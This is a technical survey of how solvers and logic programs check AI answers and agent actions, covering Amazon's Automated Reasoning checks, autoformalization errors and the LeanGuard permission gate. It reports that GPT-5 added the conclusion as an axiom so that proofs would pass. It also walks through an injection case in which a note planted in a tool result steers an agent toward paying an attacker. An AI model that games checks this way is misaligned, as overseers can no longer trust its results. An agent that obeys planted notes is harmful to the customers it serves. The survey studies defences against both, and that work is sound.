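The test used questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues took correct answers and made faulty versions of them, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. This gave 563 question-answer pairs, 377 of them correct. The service wrote the rules for each document itself, and nobody reviewed them. Running every pair three times produced 1,689 decisions:

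| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

Soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. Accuracy is the share of decisions that were right, (169 + 548)/1,689, or 42.4%. Accuracy is much lower because the service approved only 14.9% of correct answers and gave no positive verdict on the other 962. A checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would have an accuracy of 67%.

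Ten of the 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18, which is the figure someone who sees a "valid" verdict needs. An and colleagues prefer soundness because companies with thousands of requests a day want to know how likely a given request is to end in a false approval. But this likelihood depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The service approved 1.8% of the answers it should have rejected, so soundness would fall to 98.2% if the chatbot were always wrong.

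AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' test, 99% is the figure for soundness, but readers of the advertisement would probably expect the service to recognise nearly all correct answers.

An and colleagues tested other methods on the same pairs. Some use a language model as a judge. SelfCheckGPT checks whether several answers from a model disagree, and LINC has a model translate the text into logic for a theorem prover.

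| Method | False approvals (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| The same with a single translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three model judges who must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |
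| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 37.4% |

LINC's soundness was near-perfect because it could not formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases and therefore approved none of them. Much of the advantage of Amazon's service also comes from caution. The single judge with extended thinking approved nearly four times as many correct answers as the service, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% of the service's.

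An and colleagues accept the low approval rate because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. They tested revision with policies from six businesses, using rules that people had reviewed. Three rounds of revision raised the share of answers with a "valid" verdict from 9% to 46%. The service itself gave these verdicts, so they are weak evidence that the revised answers were correct. In a similar test on the 563 pairs, ten rounds raised the share from 10.5% to 23.6%. Three model judges disagreed with many of these approvals, and the disputed ones made up about 10% of all the pairs. The judges may also have been wrong.

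Human review of the rules appears to help. For the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, the service first approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 of the 18 other answers. After reviewers worked on the rules for several hours, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the others. The reviewers had used some of these tests while correcting the rules and held back only about a third, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

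### Exceptions

Much of the work on Ryanair's policy concerned exceptions. An early section of the policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not take a flight that operated. A later section grants refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denies a passenger boarding. The service had translated both passages but had not recognised the later one as an exception to the earlier one. For a passenger denied boarding, one rule required a refund and the other forbade it, so the verdict was "impossible".

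People usually assume that a specific exception overrides a general rule. Logic has no such convention. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* explains that all rules apply at once and that none has priority, so the author must write each exception into the conditions of the general rule. If employees on probation may not take leave, Rule 1 becomes:

- if full_time and months > 12 and not on_probation, then leave_allowed

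This removes the conflict but makes approval harder. The employee with 18 months' service did not mention probation, so the solver can find a scenario in which she is on probation and has no right to leave. The verdict on "yes" therefore changes from valid to satisfiable. If the rule had ten exceptions, she would have to rule out all ten to get a verdict of valid.

What people usually mean by "unless" is that the general rule applies as long as nobody has shown an exception. A closure cannot express this, because adding facts never removes a conclusion. The solution is negation as failure, which is the closed-world assumption applied to one condition at a time. Answer set programming adds this kind of negation to rules like those of Datalog:

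- full_time(ana)
- full_time(ben)
- on_probation(ben)
- leave(X) :- full_time(X), not on_probation(X)

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) explains a rule of this form as "derive A if one can derive B and cannot derive C". The program derives that Ana may take leave and that Ben may not be granted it under this rule. If a clerk adds on_probation(ana), the program no longer derives that Ana may take leave.

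Here, "not" means that the program cannot derive on_probation(ana), whereas ordinary negation would state that Ana is not on probation. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) points out this difference.

Working in rounds is no longer safe in general, because a program might use "not C" in an early round and derive C in a later one. Answer set programming therefore starts from a guess and tests it. *Neural Decision-Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (2026) gives the standard definition, which amounts to four steps:

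1. Guess a set of statements, here the three facts and leave(ana).
2. Delete every rule with a condition "not C" where C is in the guess. The rule for Ben goes, because on_probation(ben) is in the guess.
3. Remove the remaining "not" conditions. The rule for Ana becomes leave(ana) :- full_time(ana).
4. Compute the closure of what is left. If it equals the guess, the guess is an answer set.

The closure here consists of the three facts and leave(ana), so the guess passes. A guess that also included leave(ben) would fail, because no remaining rule derives it. A program without "not" has exactly one answer set, its ordinary closure. A program with "not" may have several answer sets or none. The rule "p :- not p" on its own has none. If p is in the guess, step 2 deletes the only rule that could derive it. If p is not in the guess, the rule stays and the closure contains p.

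The two ways of handling exceptions lead to different errors when information is missing. If an employee on probation does not say so, Amazon's service withholds approval, while the logic program grants the leave. Negation as failure is therefore safest where the records are complete, as a personnel department's records on probation should be.

### Policies as logic programs

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), researchers at IBM, test this approach in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*. Claude Opus 4.7 translates each policy once into an answer set program. For each question, another language model, which does not see the policy, fills in a form with the relevant facts, such as the weight of each bag. A solver then computes the answer sets, and a fixed program converts the result into a decision.

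They compared this with the more common practice of putting the whole policy in the prompt, either alone or with one worked example. The questions covered airline baggage fees, income tax, player transactions in the NBA basketball league, and workplace conduct. The conduct questions had no version with a worked example. The table gives the range of correct answers across four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters:

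| Task | Questions | Policy in the prompt | Policy as logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 300 | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 300 | 0–10% | 31% |
| NBA transactions | 216 | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 300 | 95–96% | 93–97% |

Rewording the questions also affected accuracy less with the logic programs. Nair and colleagues rewrote each question in six ways, for example by adding distractions or a frustrated tone. The largest model's score on baggage fees fell from 38% to 27% with the policy in the prompt, but only from 100% to 98% with the logic program. Not counting the one-time translation, the logic program also used about a tenth as many tokens per baggage question, because the model did not have to read the policy each time.

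On income tax, all four models scored 31% with the logic program, and their scores also matched at each level of difficulty. The models differed widely in ability, so most of the errors probably came from the program they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of the translations have gaps, and a solver reliably applies a translation even when it is incomplete.

There was no consistent benefit for workplace conduct, because its rules are simple and the hard part is interpreting a message. The model that fills in the form has to decide whether somebody is admitting to drug use at work or warning against it, and the solver cannot correct the model's answer.

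Baggage fees also show why a program may need several answer sets. If one bag travels free and the passenger has bags of different weights, the fee depends on which bag counts as free. The solver found two or three possible results for 94 of the 300 questions, and an extra instruction made it choose the cheapest.

The evidence that logic is better than ordinary code is much weaker. Nair and colleagues did not run that comparison but took accuracy figures for baggage fees from two other papers. Those figures ranged from 0% to 44% and came from different models. The models in their own comparison also benefited from a program written by the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7. A test of whether logic itself makes the difference could have Opus write one ordinary program for each policy, with each program getting its facts from the same form. Another useful test would be to have Opus answer the questions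 directly.

### Rules written by experts

A person can also write the rules directly. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, describe a simple language for this purpose. The expert defines each predicate in English and then connects the predicates with rules. A Singapore regulation against chewing gum on the railway, for example, becomes:

- InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

A language model reads a description of a situation and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown for each person. The program then applies modus ponens repeatedly and looks for contradictions. If Alex chews gum on a train, the rule implies that he is *not* chewing gum, which contradicts the description and reveals a violation. If the description does not mention whether a stranger on the same train has gum, that value stays unknown under the open-world assumption.

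When the program derives a new statement, it can also prompt the model being tested to classify the statement as true or false. If the model answers yes to 15.2 being greater than 15.12 but no to 152 being greater than 151.2, its answers contradict each other. The program can detect this without being able to compare numbers, using only the rule that multiplying two numbers by the same positive number preserves their order.

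For the main test, a researcher spent three days translating 31 of Singapore's 53 rapid transit regulations into logic. Zhang and colleagues then gave 13 models 304 scenarios, 280 with a violation and 24 without. On their own, the models detected between 11.8% and 78.3% of violations. Adding the rules raised detection by between 15.7 percentage points (DeepSeek-V3, from 78.3% to 94.0%) and 50.2 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 37.0% to 87.2%).

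The combined system reported a violation if either the model or the rules found one, so adding the rules could not reduce detections or false alarms. Six of the 13 models produced more false alarms with the rules added. Gemini 2.0 Flash had none on its own but wrongly flagged 17.4% of the safe scenarios with the rules. The extra false alarms arose mostly because models filled in the predicates inaccurately or incompletely. There were so few safe scenarios that each extra false alarm changes the rate by about four percentage points, and the test provides little evidence of how the system would perform on a railway where nearly all passengers obey the rules.

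Expert-written rules avoid errors in translating the policy but can be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues also wrote three rules for checking solutions to school mathematics problems about inequalities. The rules caught at most 52.2% of a model's wrong solutions, partly because many mistakes were of kinds they did not cover.

### Conditions that need judgement

Some conditions are hard to translate into logic, whoever writes the rules. Suppose the leave policy also requires that an absence "would not seriously disrupt the team". A variable can record whether the disruption is serious, but no rule about months or contracts determines its value, so a person or a model has to judge it.

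Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, build a checker that decides whether a text follows the instructions in a prompt. A language model breaks the instructions into separate constraints and sorts them into two kinds. For constraints such as a word count or a required title, it writes a short program that tests the text. For constraints on topic or tone, a language model judges the text. An SMT solver then combines the results according to the logical structure of the instructions.

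With GPT-4.1, the checker was right on 95.0% of 820 instructions with outputs, about half of which complied. The same model acting as sole judge was right 57.4% of the time and approved 347 outputs that broke an instruction, often because it estimated word counts instead of counting. A version that split up the constraints but had the model judge each one reached 84.1%, so both the splitting and the test programs helped. The method needs a capable model, since the small GPT-4o mini put constraints into the wrong category in 508 instructions and in one case tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

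The full checker with GPT-4.1 made 41 errors, of which 23 were false approvals and 18 were false rejections. All the false approvals occurred because the model altered the text while passing it to a test program, which then correctly approved the altered version. Ordinary software could prevent this by copying the text unchanged. Of the false rejections, 12 came from wrong judgements about topic or tone.

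The judge may still cause false approvals. Su and colleagues created the non-compliant outputs by leaving out a constraint that code can test, such as a word count, so the judge had few opportunities to approve a text with the wrong tone.

A mixed checker's verdict is guaranteed to be correct only if the instructions were split up correctly, the test programs work and the judge is right wherever its judgement affects the result. If a policy requires both 12 months' service and no serious disruption, the solver can guarantee that an employee with six months' service gets no approval, regardless of the judge's answer on disruption. For an employee with 18 months' service, the decision depends entirely on the judge. Su and colleagues therefore describe results on such constraints as "not absolute". Repeating the judgement or using a better model can reduce errors, but the solver cannot detect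 a wrong judgement that is consistent with everything else.

In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026) connect the language model and the solver more closely. SMT solvers already have specialised components for subjects such as arithmetic, and Oh and colleagues add a language model as a component for conditions written in ordinary English. The solver can then call the model while it searches. This improved accuracy in tests on content moderation and legal texts. But a language model does not follow exact rules as an arithmetic component does, so any conclusion that uses its answers depends on them being right.

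The rules can also serve as guidance. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) used Amazon's service to formalise accounting rules, then put the formal rules in the prompt of an AI agent that answers finance questions. This raised the share of correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. The agent may still break a rule in its prompt, because no program checks its answers against the rules.

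## Errors in translating sentences into logic

A sign on a laboratory door reads "All staff may not enter." It can mean that no member of staff may enter, or only that some of them may not. First-order logic, the standard logic with "for all" and "there exists", has a separate formula for each reading. Here ∀x means "for all x":

- Reading 1: ∀x (Staff(x) → ¬MayEnter(x))
- Reading 2: ¬∀x (Staff(x) → MayEnter(x))

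Suppose that Ana and Ben are the only staff, and the lock admits Ana but not Ben. A solver that checks the lock's settings against Reading 1 reports a violation, because Ana can enter. It reports no violation of Reading 2, because Ben cannot enter. Each result is correct for the formula the solver was given, but the solver cannot determine which formula whoever wrote the sign meant.

### The first translate-then-solve systems

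Two systems from 2023, *Logic-LM* and *LINC*, established the method of having a language model translate a problem into logic and a solver or theorem prover do the reasoning. *Logic-LM* guarantees the reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *LINC*, one of the methods compared with Amazon's service, improved results in nearly every setting tested. Its mistakes came from translation rather than reasoning, and they differed in kind and frequency from those of models that reason step by step in words.

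Malformed translations have become rare with newer models. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) cites earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 produced a successful proof only 10–15% of the time when they wrote both the translation and the proof. In the paper's own tests on 303 problems, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote both, with up to three revisions. Lean accepted 98–99% of GPT-5's code and 87–97% of DeepSeek-R1's. These figures are not fully comparable with the earlier ones, because Lean can accept code that contains no finished proof.

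Errors of meaning are more persistent, and mistakes in the benchmarks have made progress hard to measure. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked two collections of English sentences with reference formulas. FOLIO consists of short stories and conclusions to test against them, and MALLS of single sentences that GPT-4 wrote together with their formulas. Of the 275 entries they checked in FOLIO and the 100 in MALLS, 42.5% and 42% had a wrong formula. They corrected these and scored three models against both versions:

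| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |

On FOLIO, the original formulas hid most of the lead of Gemma 4, the newest of the three models. For sentences with only one defensible reading, it scored 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS. The strongest models of late 2026 are much larger and would probably do better. However, the test gave the models the predicates, so they could not choose bad ones.

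Translating a whole document correctly is harder than translating a single sentence. Brunello and colleagues cite about 80% accuracy for o3-mini on single sentences. If errors were independent, the model would translate all six sentences of a typical FOLIO story correctly only about 26% of the time.

### Kinds of error

Some errors affect the structure of a formula. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∧ means "and":

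| Error | Sentence | Faithful formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if" read as "if" | Ana may enter only if she has a badge. | MayEnter(ana) → Badge(ana) | Badge(ana) → MayEnter(ana) |
| Wrong quantifier scope | There is one key that opens every door. | ∃x (Key(x) ∧ ∀y (Door(y) → Opens(x, y))) | ∀y (Door(y) → ∃x (Key(x) ∧ Opens(x, y))) |
| Missing predicate | All staff with a badge may enter. | ∀x ((Staff(x) ∧ Badge(x)) → MayEnter(x)) | ∀x (Staff(x) → MayEnter(x)) |

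With the wrong formula in the first row, a solver concludes from Ana's badge that she may enter. This doesn't follow from the sentence, because she may have to meet other conditions too. The wrong formula in the second row allows a different key for each door, and the one in the third row admits staff who have no badge.

A formula can also have the right structure but the wrong predicate. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max *adores*. Its answer was wrong, and a second language model that reviewed the translation did not flag the change.

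Other errors come from premises that the text leaves out because readers supply them. In another problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The answer is yes, but a proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals in the host city wins the most at the Games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, so it could not derive the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom but still reported its answer as uncertain.

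DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, making it identical to the conclusion. The proof was trivial and the verdict, "true", was right, but the formula did not match the sentence. Errors like this are hard to find. According to *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), parsers and theorem provers detect errors of form but not of meaning, so researchers measure the accuracy of the final answers instead of checking the meaning directly. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) notes that a wrong formula may go unnoticed if it does not affect the reasoning for the question at hand.

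Results on the FOLIO benchmark suggest that wrong formulas often still produce the right verdict. When Brunello and colleagues ran a solver on FOLIO's original formulas, its answer differed from the benchmark's answer for only 18% of the problems, although far more of the formulas were wrong. Such an error does little harm in a puzzle solved once, but a company that translates a policy once and applies it to thousands of questions will eventually receive a question for which the error matters.

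### Testing a translation without a reference

Developers usually have no reference formula to compare a translation with, so they use several other tests. The translating model's mistake can recur in some of these tests.

#### Agreement between translations

Comparing several translations of a sentence, as Amazon's service does, reveals a dropped "not" if only some of them drop it. But a model that tends to choose Reading 1 for the laboratory sign will probably choose it every time, so all the translations will agree. Using different models makes a shared mistake less likely, but the models may have learned the same tendency from similar text.

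#### Translating back into prose

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a rule into logic, turn the formula back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The test can miss omissions. Suppose the rule is "Staff may enter if they have a badge and have signed in", and the first formula leaves out signing in. The new English sentence describes that formula, so it does not mention signing in either, and the second formula matches the first.

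Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law into logic. The two formulas produced for each rule were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. When the formulas differed, a model identified the faulty step and redid it, up to three times. This raised the share of equivalent pairs to between 79% and 86%, or to 91% and 95% when Claude identified the faulty steps for GPT-5.2. These figures do not measure how many formulas are correct, because the repairs were meant only to make the two formulas agree.

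One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's first formulas without knowing the test results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the rule. Eight of the 11 that had failed were also faithful, which means that in those cases the difference arose in a later step. In this small sample, a pass was therefore fairly good evidence that a formula was faithful, but most failures were false alarms. The rules that no repair method could fix often contained exceptions, nested conditions, or limits that depended on another quantity.

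#### Solver feedback

A proof assistant or solver can return its error messages to the model, which then revises the formula. This works well when the formula is malformed. Feedback about a failed proof is riskier, because the model can make the proof succeed by changing the assumptions.

Kim and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5 translate each problem first and then write a proof without changing the translation. In 107 of 909 runs, it added an axiom anyway. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, this axiom was the conclusion itself. These cases tended to follow failed attempts at a proof. A program can detect such additions by comparing the two versions of the translation, but not a mistake already in the first version, such as DeepSeek-R1's translation of the Olympic premise. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no sign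 that the models systematically distorted translations to make proofs succeed. The models usually reported failure instead.

#### Human review

People do not share a model's training, but they also make mistakes. The creators of MALLS had described its test sentences as human-checked, but Brunello and colleagues found errors in 42% of their sample. The two reviewers who found these errors had both studied logic, yet they initially disagreed on whether a formula was correct in 7% of the MALLS entries and 9.1% of the FOLIO entries. They disagreed slightly more often on whether a sentence was ambiguous.

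A model can save reviewers time by sorting the formulas. Brunello and colleagues used Gemma 4 to judge each one, and it flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. They then simulated a reviewer who starts with the flagged and uncertain formulas and corrects every error. To make 90% of the formulas correct, this reviewer would have to read 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS, compared with 76% of either dataset in random order. The formulas that the model approved come last, so errors among them are the most likely to remain.

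### FOL-Proof: readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, take the verdict away from language models altogether. Their program derives the possible readings of a sentence from a grammar and compares the model's formula with each. For "Every student read a book", it works as follows:

1. A parser analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar of English. Its output leaves the order of "every" and "a" open.
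2. Another program lists the permitted orders.
3. Fixed rules turn each order into a formula. In one, every student read some book, perhaps a different one each. In the other, they all read the same book.
4. The solver Z3 tests whether the model's formula and a reading can ever differ in truth value. If they cannot, the two are equivalent, and the program certifies the formula.

The program rejects a formula only after comparing it with every reading it can handle and finding no match. If the search is incomplete or the solver runs out of time, the program abstains. It accepts small differences in predicate names, such as "saw" for "see", but not synonyms.

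#### Results on simple English

Clark and Katz compared FOL-Proof with other tests on correct formulas and on formulas with one deliberate error, such as a missing "not". They used sentences from ProofWriter and a new set of 2,000 longer examples called LongFaithCheck. The table gives the share of correct formulas that each test accepted and the share of wrong ones that it rejected:

| Test | ProofWriter: correct, accepted | ProofWriter: wrong, rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct, accepted | LongFaithCheck: wrong, rejected |
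|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Back-translation, compared by a solver | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Back-translation, compared by a language model | 53.0% | 86.3% | 59.1% | 68.4% |

The other tests used models from 2024 with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so current models would probably narrow the gap. The ProofWriter figures also cover only some of the sentences. On all 8,049 sentences, FOL-Proof accepted 77.8% of the correct formulas and abstained on the rest.

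FOL-Proof's verdicts on translations produced by language models agreed with the references in 99.7% to 100% of cases across four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks accounted for 52 wrong approvals, 42 of which involved sentences like "Cats are not reptiles". The program certified the formula for "Not every cat is a reptile", a reading that the grammar permits but few speakers would intend. Clark and Katz suggest that such cases could count as ambiguous, which would raise accuracy on both benchmarks to 100%. However, a certificate establishes only that the formula matches a grammatically possible reading, so a company's policy could be certified with a meaning the company did not intend.

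FOL-Proof also handles only a narrow range of sentences. It accepts plain statements about properties and relations between two things, with "every", "some", "not", "and", "or" and certain uses of "if". It excludes words such as "may" and "must", most relative clauses, and pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, so it could not check the laboratory sign or most company policies. Each new subject also needs a profile that specifies, for example, whether "the cat" is a name or a description. Clark and Katz wrote these profiles with help from a language model, then tested them and kept them fixed. An error in a profile could affect every verdict that relies on it.

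Abstaining can leave most questions unanswered when each question depends on many sentences. On ProofWriter, a system that required a certificate for every sentence answered 25.5% of the questions, all correctly. A system that used the first well-formed translation answered 89.8%, and 85.2% of its answers were right.

FOL-Proof can also help a model correct its translations. In one test, a model had three more attempts at each of 500 rejected translations. It produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases when it was told only that the last attempt had failed, and in 22.8% when it received a short diagnosis. The share rose to 62.6% when the feedback included the formulas of permitted readings, but the model could then copy one.

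### Entailment graphs: erring in a known direction

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, accept that a formula may not exactly match a statement's intended meaning and try to control the direction of the error. A formula is *sufficient* if everything that satisfies it also satisfies the statement. Such a formula is safe to enforce, although it may block some things the statement allows. A formula is *necessary* if everything that satisfies the statement also satisfies the formula. Others can safely rely on such a formula, although it may guarantee less than the statement does.

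One of their examples is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". Suppose card-industry rules require proof that each sender is authorised to make payments. "Every request carries valid credentials" is a necessary condition for meeting the requirement, because a request without them is not authenticated, but it is not sufficient, because the credentials might not cover payments. "Every request comes with a mutual exchange of certificates and a signed payment token" is a sufficient condition.

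#### Searching the graph

To build the entailment graph, a language model first proposes several formulas for a statement. A solver then groups the equivalent ones and draws an arrow from each formula to every weaker one it implies.

To find the weakest sufficient formula, a program starts from the strongest and tries to move along the arrows. Suppose it has reached a sufficient formula u, and an arrow leads to a weaker formula v. Everything that satisfies v satisfies either u or the difference between them:

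v is equivalent to u ∨ (v ∧ ¬u)

Since the formula u is already known to be sufficient for the statement, v is sufficient exactly when the statement holds in every case where v is true and u is false. The program therefore asks a language model only about those cases. A search in the opposite direction finds the strongest necessary formula.

Another example shows how this differs from a majority vote. A rule requires all methods in an API Gateway stage to have logging switched on. A stage is a published version of a programming interface, and its methods are the operations it offers. Let M mean that the stage has at least one method, and L that every method it has is logged. Of the ten formulas that the model proposed, three were equivalent to M ∧ L, four were equivalent to M → L, and the other three fell into two smaller groups. A majority vote would pick M → L. The two formulas differ only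 when ¬M holds, meaning that the stage has no methods, and the language model did not classify such a stage as compliant. The program therefore kept M ∧ L, which was right because Amazon's cloud treats a stage without logging as a violation. When the answer is unclear, ¬M also shows exactly what to ask a person, in this case whether a stage with no methods complies.

#### What Acar and Goldweber measured

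They began with 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud. For 44 of them, all of the model's formulas were equivalent, so there was no arrow to check and a mistake common to all of them would have gone unnoticed. For the other 20, an expert judged the selected formulas, using test configurations deployed on the cloud. "Unsafe" in the table means that the formula allows something the rule forbids:

| Method | Matches the expert's choice | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula selected |
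|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| The same model judges each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row suggests that the graph itself helps, since the same model did far worse when it compared whole formulas with the rule.

Acar and Goldweber give a Lean-checked proof that the search is safe if the language model never wrongly accepts a step. Wrongly rejecting a step only leaves the formula stricter than necessary. To test this condition on the 20 rules, they had a solver recheck the 30 steps the model had accepted. The solver confirmed 22, found one wrong and could not decide seven. The wrong step did not affect the selected formulas.

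The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, both proposed the formulas and judged the steps, so it could misread a rule the same way twice. In a larger test of 152 statements, reviewers found three selected formulas that were unsafe because the model had wrongly accepted a step. In another ten cases, none of the proposed formulas was sufficient. The search should have selected nothing in these cases, but the program assumes that the strongest formulas are sufficient, so it returned one anyway. Acar and Goldweber count these ten cases as abstentions and report that 149 of the 152 results were safe. If the ten are counted as errors, 139 results (91%) were safe. The true number may be lower, because the reviewers looked only at selections that Claude had flagged as suspect.

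## Permission rules for the actions of AI agents

A mistake in a rule matters more when the rule controls what an AI system does. If a chatbot wrongly promises a refund, an employee can correct the statement. If an agent pays the refund, the shop has to get the money back. An agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing tool calls and reading the results. A checker for agents therefore has to decide before each call runs, and it looks for a permission to act instead of support for a statement. The shop could give its agent this rule:

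- {returnable, unopened, customer has confirmed} / the agent may pay the refund

The agent proposes a call, and a program outside the model looks up the premises in the shop's records. The program forwards the call only if it can derive the permission from those records. It ignores what the model writes about the facts, because the model may be wrong or someone may have misled it.

Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argues for such checks with the same formula as LeCun. According to *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), he said that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves a success rate of about 35% after 1,000 steps. The formula gives 37%, and only if errors are independent and never corrected. A check before each call stops errors that break a rule, but not errors that break none, such as ordering the wrong kettle.

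### Default deny and default allow

Policies for actions usually consist of permits and forbids, and a forbid normally overrides a permit. That leaves calls to which no rule applies. Under default deny, the checker refuses them, and under default allow, it lets them through:

| Does a permit apply? | Does a forbid apply? | Default deny | Default allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | allowed | allowed |
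| no | yes | refused | refused |
| yes | yes | refused | refused |
| no | no | refused | allowed |

The two conventions differ only in the last row, where the policy has a gap. A forgotten permit under default deny makes a task fail, which somebody is likely to notice, whereas a forgotten forbid under default allow lets a harmful call through, and nobody may notice until it has done damage. Default deny is the closed-world assumption applied to permissions. The returns policy needs the open-world reading, but default deny still suits it, because refusing an action is not the same as claiming that the policy forbids it.

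The rules conflict in the third row. Letting forbid rules override permit rules avoids the "impossible" verdicts that Amazon's service returned for Ryanair's refund policy, but it can hide a drafting error. If the shop permits refunds for damaged goods and forbids them for clearance goods, the checker refuses a refund for a damaged clearance kettle, whether or not the shop intended this.

### LeanGuard: checking each call

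LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, uses default deny and adds a third kind of rule, the requirement, which must hold whenever it applies. It allows a call if and only if four conditions are met:

- at least one permit applies
- every requirement that applies is met
- no forbid applies
- the program evaluated all the rules without an error

The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose a rule requires that an account *not* be blocked, but the account's record is missing. With negation as failure, the program would treat the requirement as met because it could not derive that the account is blocked. LeanGuard instead reports an error and refuses the call.

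Rules can also refer to earlier events through three operators. *Once* means an event happened at an earlier point, such as the agent reading an order before changing it. *Previous* means a condition held at the last relevant event. *Since* means a condition has held continuously from an earlier event until now. A rule's author can limit each operator to a period of time, or to events about one customer or one order.

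The main test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each company has a policy written in ordinary English. An AI authoring tool drafted the Lean version of these policies, and people reviewed and corrected it. The Lean version has 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines, and covers only the parts of the policies that can be enforced by checking tool calls. Every prohibition is written as a requirement, so there are no forbid rules.

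#### One call, refused and then allowed

In Sankar and colleagues' example, a customer wants to exchange an item for one with a different price. When the agent looks up the order, the result contains a note that an attacker has planted. The note falsely states that the customer has already approved the exchange, and it leads the agent to put the price difference on the attacker's gift card. Without a guard, the exchange goes through. With LeanGuard, it proceeds as follows:

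1. The agent proposes the exchange with the gift card.
2. LeanGuard reads the shop's database and its own journal of earlier events. The planted note is only text in a tool's output, so it does not count as evidence.
3. Two requirements fail, and LeanGuard refuses the call. It returns the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer to confirm.
4. The agent asks, and the customer confirms on a screen that the agent does not control.
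5. The agent proposes the exchange again. LeanGuard allows it and records it before the tool runs.

| Requirement | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the customer | met | met |
| The order has been delivered | met | met |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | not met | met |
| The customer has confirmed this exact exchange | not met | met |

The confirmation covers only the details the customer saw, and the agent can use it only once. Recording the call before it runs prevents the agent from repeating the exchange if the tool is slow to respond.

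#### What the theorem assumes

LeanGuard's evaluator, the program that applies the rules, is ordinary executable code. To prove it correct, Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of the rules a second time in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events. They proved in Lean that the evaluator and this definition agree for every possible history. The gate is therefore sound and complete with respect to the formal policy. Lean checks these proofs once, when somebody builds the policy. For each call, LeanGuard only runs the evaluator, so it doesn't need to search for a proof, which could fail or take too long.

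The guarantee depends on accurate records, a gate that no consequential call bypasses, and the formal policy. The theorem takes that policy as given, so if a reviewer overlooked a condition in the English text, the gate correctly enforces a policy without that condition.

Another weakness is that the theorem covers only whether a matching, unused confirmation exists, not whether the customer really agreed. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and decided from the conversation whether the customer had consented. Some of its records were wrong, including one approval that left out the customer's limit on the payment.

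#### Violations and completed tasks

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted the 278 tasks under three conditions. In one, LeanGuard only told the agent that the call had not run. In another, it also returned the failed rules and a hint:

| | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Attempts in which a forbidden call changed records | at least 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
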